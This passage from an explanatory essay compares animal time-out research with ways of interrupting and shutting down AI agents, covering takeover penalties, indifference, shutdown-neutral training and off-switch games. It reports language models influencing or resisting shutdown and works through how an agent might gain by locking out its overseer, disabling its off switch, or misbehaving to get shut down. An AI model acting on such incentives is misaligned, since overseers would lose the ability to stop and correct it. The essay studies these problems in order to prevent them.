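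A way to leave, like the second key in Appel's experiment, shows which situations a subject would rather end. In these conversations, the model causes the interruption instead of resisting it, which also suggests that models do not try to avoid every interruption. Whether they do may depend on what the interruption ends, as with time-out.

But Ensign and colleagues did not test whether models leave because leaving ends the conversation, which would have to be true if this were escape. Developers do not deliberately train models to leave, and a model normally learns nothing from leaving a conversation. It may leave an abusive user because people in its training text do. The rates at which models left also varied with the wording of the option and the order of the choices, which makes it harder to interpret them as stable preferences. To test for escape, researchers could make the exit useless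 for some models during training, so that the abuse continued after they used it, and see whether they stopped using it.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have repeatedly interrupted a language model during training and later measured whether it avoids interruption. The gridworld experiments did this with much simpler agents. To test language models, researchers could train identical copies of one model on the same tasks, never interrupting some copies and interrupting others in 10 percent or 40 percent of their tasks. The model would see a notice shortly before each interruption and could ask for more time. Unfinished tasks would earn no reward.

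For half of the interrupted copies, asking for more time would postpone the interruption long enough to finish the task, and for the rest it would have no effect. If models learn avoidance as pigeons do, copies should ask more often as they are interrupted more, but only if asking works for them. If the models are only trying to finish their assigned task, all the copies should ask about equally often when they first receive an interruption notice in a new kind of task.

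Training could reinforce requests for more time only if the copies occasionally made them from the start. A model that asks after one notice in a thousand will ask only about twice in 2,000 notices. The experimenters could solve this by prompting every copy to ask in some early tasks.

Frequent interruptions would also leave a copy with fewer finished tasks, so it might become a worse problem solver. To control for this, another group could lose the same number of tasks to an unannounced technical fault. A further group could see the notices only after finishing its work, to check whether the notices alone make a model more likely to ask for more time. The later tests should include tasks that are already finished, requests that the model can verify and a clear instruction to comply. If a model that had often been interrupted still asked for more time when it had nothing left to do, the aim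 of finishing the task could not explain why.

A cheaper experiment could use Biyani and colleagues' method and add earlier interruptions to the recordings, so that a model reads that its operator has already stopped it once, five times or twenty times. This would show whether a model resists more when it has read about earlier interruptions, but not whether interruption during training has the same effect, because reading about interruptions does not change the model's policy the way losing reward to them might.

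## Interruption schemes that penalize, stay neutral or inform

Developers can decide in advance how an agent values interruption. If they penalize it, the agent learns to avoid whatever led to it. They can also try to make the agent indifferent, so that it neither resists interruptions nor seeks them. Or they can design the agent to treat an interruption as evidence of what its overseer wants. The time-out experiments suggest how each design could go wrong. Most of these predictions rest on analogy, but robotics researchers have tested a few directly.

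### A penalty for each takeover

People who train robots often watch them work and take over when something goes wrong. A robot can learn by copying these corrections, but it may end up no better than the person who made them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeover itself as the training signal, because people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. The paper's example is a safety driver who brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

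In RLIF, the robot's only reward is −1 for the last step before a person takes over and 0 for every other step. The person may steer for a few steps before handing back control.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors of varying skill. Some usually took over when they rated the robot's action clearly below their own, and others took over at random. The table gives the robots' average scores, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100:

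| Task | Takeovers after poor actions | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 |
| Hopping on one leg | 109 | 91 |

This difference in the robots' results matches the prediction from the 1977 pigeon experiment, in which darkness reduced pecking only when the pecks caused it. The hopping robot still scored well with random takeovers, perhaps because the training data also included the supervisors' actions.

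The hopping robot reached a score of 108 even when its supervisor scored only about 15 by itself. With a human operator, a real robot arm took 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole, and then succeeded every time.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, kept the ordinary task reward and spread the penalty over several steps. If *t* is the last step before a takeover, the reward for the step *i* places earlier becomes

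*r̃*(*t* − *i*) = *r*(*t* − *i*) − λρ^*i*, for *i* = 0, 1, …, *I* − 1.

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, λ is the size of the penalty, *I* is the number of steps penalized, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the penalty shrinks going back from the takeover. With λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and *I* = 3, the penalty is 0.1 for the last step before a takeover, 0.05 for the step before that and 0.025 for the one before that. Earlier steps are penalized less because they are less likely to have caused the takeover.

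Only the first few takeovers in an episode carry a penalty. If the limit is three, the penalties in this example add up to at most 0.525, so a reward of 1 for finishing the task still outweighs them. Without a limit, a robot that needed a lot of help could lose more reward to penalties than it gained by finishing the task.

Iavorskaia and colleagues gave the robot five tasks, such as inserting pegs and routing a cable. The robot began with a policy copied from 20 demonstrations and learned corrections to it. After ten minutes of training, it did better on every task than both a robot that learned the whole policy with human help and one that refined its policy without help. The penalty made training considerably more efficient, but copying the human corrections was critical to performance.

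### A reason to evade the supervisor

Penalizing takeovers gives the agent a reason to prevent them, even when they would help. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, used such a penalty for simulated cars. A car earned 10 points for completing a maneuver, lost 10 for crashing, and lost 10 whenever a person took the wheel. They penalized only the moment of takeover, because the person was driving after that.

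Suppose the person always completes the maneuver safely. Leaving out smaller rewards for smooth driving and the right speed, a takeover then earns the car −10 + 10 = 0. If the car could somehow lock the person out, and had a probability *p* of crashing, it would earn

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*.

This is more than 0 whenever *p* is below one half, so the car would earn more by locking the person out even with a 40 percent chance of crashing. Without the penalty, a takeover would earn 10, and locking the person out could never earn more.

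This is a calculation, not a finding, because the cars in the experiment had no way to lock anyone out. A robot arm on a workbench can't do much about its operator either, but an agent that can change its own monitoring software might be able to. Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to disable its off switch without any separate penalty for being stopped.

### Many ways to avoid being stopped

An agent can also avoid interruptions by doing nothing useful. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) explain that this happens because the agent can learn from an interruption what to stop doing, but not what to do instead.

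Their argument starts from the share of its time that an agent spends taking each action *a* in each situation *s*, with later steps counting for less. Call this share *d*(*s*, *a*). If the overseer interrupts that action in that situation with probability φ(*s*, *a*), the agent's overall rate of interruption is

the sum of *d*(*s*, *a*) × φ(*s*, *a*) over all situations and actions.

Each policy gives one set of shares, and the sets that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a flat-faced solid, usually in many dimensions. The interruption rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the policies with the lowest rate are those whose shares lie on one particular face, which may be a single corner.

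The face is a single point when the overseer interrupts every action except the best one, so the agent can avoid interruption only by doing the task well. If the overseer interrupts just one dangerous action, the face contains every policy that avoids that action, including useless ones. Suppose a spacecraft can land, hover or crash, for real rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the overseer interrupts only crashes. Landing and hovering then avoid interruption equally well, but their real rewards differ by 1. Pronovost and colleagues use this gap between the best and worst policies on the face to measure how informative the interruptions are.

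One test of the idea used a simulated lunar lander. The overseer, a computer program, stopped the lander when it came down too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the lander learned to avoid the ground altogether, so it was rarely stopped but did not land. Its behavior also varied a lot between training runs, since nothing in the training favored one way of avoiding interruptions over another.

Sidman similarly argued that punishment stops behavior without teaching a replacement. The lander is a tested example of this in a machine. It is only an analogy for children, because a child who goes to time-out usually has other reasons to learn good behavior, such as praise or wanting to play with a sibling.

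### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, residual intervention fine-tuning or RIFT, uses an earlier policy that already captures something about the task. This prior policy might come from copying demonstrations. The agent learns to maximize the expected value of

Σ γ^*t* × [−φ(*s*, *a*) − ω × KL(π, π₀)],

where *s* and *a* are the situation and action at step *t*. The KL divergence measures how far the choices of the new policy, π, depart from those of the prior policy, π₀, in that situation. The weight ω is small, so the agent mainly avoids interruptions, but among the ways to do so it favors those closest to its prior policy. A lander whose prior policy was to descend will therefore go on descending, only more carefully.

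They proved that, in an idealized setting, this never makes interruptions more frequent than under the prior policy. RLIF has no such guarantee, because its underlying algorithm favors varied actions over familiar ones.

In simulations, RIFT also coped much better with an overseer who reacted late or raised false alarms:

| Condition | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
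| Overseer reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Overseer reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False alarm in about 80% of episodes | 47% | 92% |
| False alarm in about 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

A late interruption puts the penalty on the wrong step. Players of the pirate game, whose losses also came late, faced a similar problem.

When the overseer interrupted descents even at speeds the expert used, RIFT landers learned to come down more slowly than in any demonstration. Some circled back for a second attempt after failing to land. So staying near the prior policy did not prevent them from finding new solutions.

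The remedy depends on a prior policy that contains information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues used a prior policy trained only to avoid interruptions, RIFT barely changed that policy's success rate of nearly 50 percent. Some RIFT landers also crashed when the overseer watched only their horizontal movement, because crashing did not bring an interruption. The researchers did not test the method with human overseers.

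### Stopping without a penalty

Another experiment by Pronovost and colleagues comes close to time-out. They removed the penalty for interruptions but ended the episode at each one, and had the algorithm treat that end as final. The lander learned to avoid interruptions, although without a penalty it should have kept its prior policy, and its success rate collapsed.

The lander avoided interruptions because they cut off its later rewards. The lost-reward view of time-out predicts this, and testing it on the lander removes the need to guess whether the subject also dislikes the interruption itself. Pronovost and colleagues solved the problem much as Pardo and colleagues recommend, by including the estimated value of continuing in the learning target. Developers who want an interruption to carry no penalty therefore need a correction like this as well as an explicit penalty of zero.

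### When people step in

A penalty for takeovers works best if people take over right after a mistake. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded when eight people took over from a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model. If *V*(*t*) is the estimated value of the robot's situation at step *t*, a takeover is likely when

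*V*(*t*) − *V*(*t* − *k*) < δ,

meaning that the value has risen by less than δ over the last *k* steps. The model identified 61 percent of the steps at which people intervened in data it had not been fitted to, compared with 45 percent for a model based on single bad actions. But people intervened at only 17.5 percent of the steps where it predicted they would, so much of their timing remains unexplained.

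If a robot has made no progress for 20 steps, RLIF penalizes only the last step, although that step may have been no worse than the others. Parents may create the same problem when they wait until they lose patience to intervene. In a test with four people supervising, RLIF learned neither of two tasks within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Luo and colleagues had better results with a human operator, but that operator was an expert and the tasks were different.

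Takeovers are also a poor guide to what the robot should do. People's actions during takeovers implied a route to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times in deliberate demonstrations. About 30 percent of takeovers left the robot farther from its goal.

Q-OIL therefore gives the robot a bonus for each step under human control, rather than penalizing takeovers or relying mainly on copying them. The bonus encourages the robot to explore where people have steered it, but the robot could learn to get itself taken over. In ordinary value learning, the value of a situation counts toward the step that led to it. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the step just before a takeover would also gain about 0.5, although the robot was probably failing then. The monkeys that made errors to get time-outs had a similar incentive.

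To prevent this, Teegavarapu and colleagues kept two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other is based only on the task and supplies the value of what comes next, so the step before a takeover gains nothing from the bonus. With a single estimate, robots did worse as the bonus grew, and an agent in a small navigation task got stuck. Q-OIL, which uses both estimates, succeeded 10 to 50 percent more often than competing methods. These experiments also tested in machines the prediction that rewarding interruptions can reinforce the behavior that causes them.

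### Paying the agent for what it loses

A penalty makes little sense when an overseer stops an agent for reasons unrelated to its behavior, such as rain. *Utility Indifference*, a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong, who later coauthored *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proposes a way to make the agent neutral about being stopped. When the overseer stops it, the agent receives a compensatory reward equal to what it expects to lose. If it expects a return of 10 from continuing and 2 from being stopped, it receives 8, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing the interruption.

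In an analogous experiment with rats, Kaufman and Baron found that milk offset the effect of a time-out. But the experiment does not show whether the rats had become indifferent to the combination of milk and time-out or would have worked to get it.

The compensation has to be accurate. If the correct amount is 8, the agent gains 1 by getting itself stopped when the overseer gives 9, and gains 1 by staying on when the overseer gives 7. An overseer who relies on the agent's own value estimates will get the amount wrong whenever those estimates are wrong.

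Even accurate compensation can lead an agent to choose the less valuable task. If the operator fully compensates the warehouse robot on rainy days, every trip outside is worth 1 to the robot, so it always goes out. But the warehouse gets a box only half the time, so each trip is worth 0.5 to the owner, less than the 0.6 from sorting. An agent that ignores interruptions cannot plan around them, and Q-learning has the same drawback because it is indifferent to them. This hardly matters if the interruptions end after training, but it does matter if the rain keeps causing them.

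An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working. Thorstad quotes a list of requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for agents that cooperate with correction. Such an agent should tolerate being turned off and should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. An agent that receives exact compensation would tolerate being turned off, but it would leave the button broken if repairing it took a minute away from its work.

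### No preference between short and long runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed another kind of neutrality, which does not require calculating compensation. Developers would train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until the agent shuts down. The agent would prefer a ten-step run with two coins to a ten-step run with one, but would have no preference between a ten-step run and a fifty-step run.

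Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that such an agent would not spend resources on making one length more likely than another, and so would not spend them on resisting shutdown. A lack of preference is also less easily upset by small changes in reward than exact indifference is. One extra coin in the longer of two runs would lead an exactly indifferent agent to choose that run, but would not create a preference in an agent that had none.

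The training method, DReST, scores the coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so a long run does not bring a higher reward just because it offers more coins. DReST also reduces the reward when the agent repeats a run length it has chosen before.

Suppose an agent always collects every coin it can, and repeating a length multiplies the second reward by 0.9. Choosing the long run twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the agent cannot remember its first choice, the best it can do is pick each of the two lengths half the time. It then repeats itself half the time and earns 1.95 on average.

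Thornley and colleagues measure neutrality by the formula

−Σ *p*(*l*) log₂ *p*(*l*),

where *p*(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the long run 90 percent of the time scores 0.47. In small gridworlds, Thornley and colleagues found that agents trained with DReST learned to be neutral in this sense and to collect coins effectively.

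Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. In a new kind of test, the language models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues report these results for two of the models:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
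|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, reduced to 0.30 | 0.59, reduced to 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42, reduced to 0.23 | 0.53, reduced to 0.00 |

The training looks almost completely successful on the second measure, but the first matters more if a model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. Qwen would then still influence its shutdown in about three in ten cases. The changes were smaller in a version of the study with four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained on a conventional reward, or 17 to 27 points lower when the model had little to gain.

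Time-out research is only a loose analogy, because nobody has trained an animal to be indifferent to how long a session lasts. But Appel's pigeons showed that equal rewards do not guarantee indifferent behavior, which is a reason to test how trained agents behave instead of relying on the reward design.

The proposal also covers only interruptions that change the length of a run. An overseer might instead override one action and let the run continue to its usual end. The agent may then collect fewer coins in a run of the same length, so it still has a reason to avoid the override, for instance by hiding what it is about to do.

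### Thorstad's argument about cost

Thorstad objects that this kind of training carries a high "safety tax", meaning it makes agents safer by making them perform worse. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button, which gives it time to collect both available coins. A conventional agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time.

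If the short run yields 1 coin and the long one 2, the conventional agent collects 2 coins and the neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long run yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and misses nearly half of what it could have had. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because it collects every coin available at each run length. Cullen and colleagues' finding that neutral agents scored 11 to 18 percent higher on usefulness than conventional agents therefore doesn't answer the objection. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

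Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they do not pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for evasion. The reasoning is bad because paying affects whether they go to jail. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best for each length without considering that it could choose a better length.

How much this matters depends on the task. An agent that cannot affect how long it runs loses nothing, but a delivery robot that needs to recharge could lose a lot if it is indifferent between recharging and running out of battery.

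Thorstad accepts that some safety measures are worth their downsides, but wants better evidence about the source and extent of shutdown resistance before developers accept this loss of performance. The shutdown tests partly support this view, since clear instructions stopped most of the resistance with little downside. But some resistance remained, and the tests did not involve serious harm. A developer who expects much more dangerous agents may reasonably accept a larger loss of performance.

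### Treating a stop as information

An overseer usually has a reason to stop an agent, and an agent that wants what the overseer wants could learn from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) presents a simple model of this idea. A robot is considering an action without knowing how much a person would value it. It can disable its off switch and act at once, turn itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

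Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, and turning off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, a robot that waits gets 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. The table shows what each option is worth on average when the robot is 60 or 95 percent sure that the action is good:

| Option | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 |
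| Wait for a person who is never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |

The robot that is 60 percent sure gains by waiting, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. It lets the person switch it off because the person has information it lacks, and it needs no penalty or compensation to do so.

The other column shows how this can fail. A robot that is 95 percent sure does better by disabling the switch if the person is wrong more than 5 percent of the time. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting, even for a person who never made mistakes. So a robot may defer while it is learning what people want and stop once it thinks it knows. This is most dangerous when the robot is confident and mistaken. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's best choice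 depends on only five statistics.

Deference can also fail when the person is rational but lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a robot and a person who each see only part of the situation. Suppose the robot can see that an action is worth 10, but the person would switch it off because the action looks harmful to them. Waiting for the person's decision is then worth 0, so the robot has a reason to disable its switch even though it has the same goal as the person. To prevent this, the person would need to learn what the robot knows and trust what it reports.

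*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies shutdown in a broader version of this game, in which the person sends the robot a shutdown instruction along with preferences about its work. The robot can block its shutdown, cause it or defer. One requirement is that preferences about the work and about shutdown should not depend on each other. This resembles the neutral designs, so the two approaches can be combined.

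### Whether a request changes the agent's mind

Thorstad uses the idea of interruption as information to challenge a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. The theorem shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting off the street and still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, a shutdown request should make an agent think that carrying on could be harmful, and it may then prefer to stop.

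This reply requires the agent to understand what people want and to care about it. In research on punishment, some players of the pirate game did not change their choices after an explanation, which suggests, again by analogy, that understanding is not always enough.

Tests on language models provide some direct evidence. Biyani and colleagues sent agents a message that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Without a signature check, the agents failed to comply in 0.9 percent of tests on SWE-bench and 3.1 percent on Terminal-Bench. When the message instead ordered them to stop because they had nearly used up their token budget, the figures were 20.6 and 31.1 percent. Only the emergency message suggests that carrying on might do harm, but it also mentioned a human overseer, so the agents may have responded to authority rather than to what the request implied.

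An agent that treats interruptions as information can also be misled by false information, such as the hidden requests that usually stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro. A signature check helps, but it takes extra time and has to be secure. The approach also requires the overseer's attention, because a robot that waits for a decision is useful only if someone is there to make it.

### Agents that want to be shut down

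Goldstein and Robinson's 2025 paper *Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal, which makes shutdown the opposite of a penalty. Developers get useful work from the agent by making the work its means of reaching that goal. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown. If it escaped human control, it could be expected to turn itself off, which would warn its developers.

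*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a simple agent of this kind, which Martin and colleagues modeled in 2016. The agent receives a negative reward at every step, except in a shutdown state where its reward is 0. If it knows its environment and chooses optimally, it shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. If the reward is −1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, running forever has a return of −10, so the agent would accept a single immediate penalty of up to 10 to be shut down at once.

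To get work from such an agent, developers have to control its access to shutdown. Redd and colleagues' monkeys switched to a new error when the old one stopped bringing time-outs. By analogy, a shutdown-seeking agent would have reason to misbehave if that made its overseers turn it off. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, finishing its task takes 50 steps, and doing something alarming gets it shut down in 5. Ignoring discounting, it would lose 50 points by working and 5 by misbehaving. It might also threaten to do harm unless someone shuts it down.

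Plummer and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in a preschool by giving instructions at a set pace, so that the children could no longer escape them by misbehaving. An overseer can't easily do the same with a dangerous agent, because ignoring its misbehavior would mean leaving it switched on.
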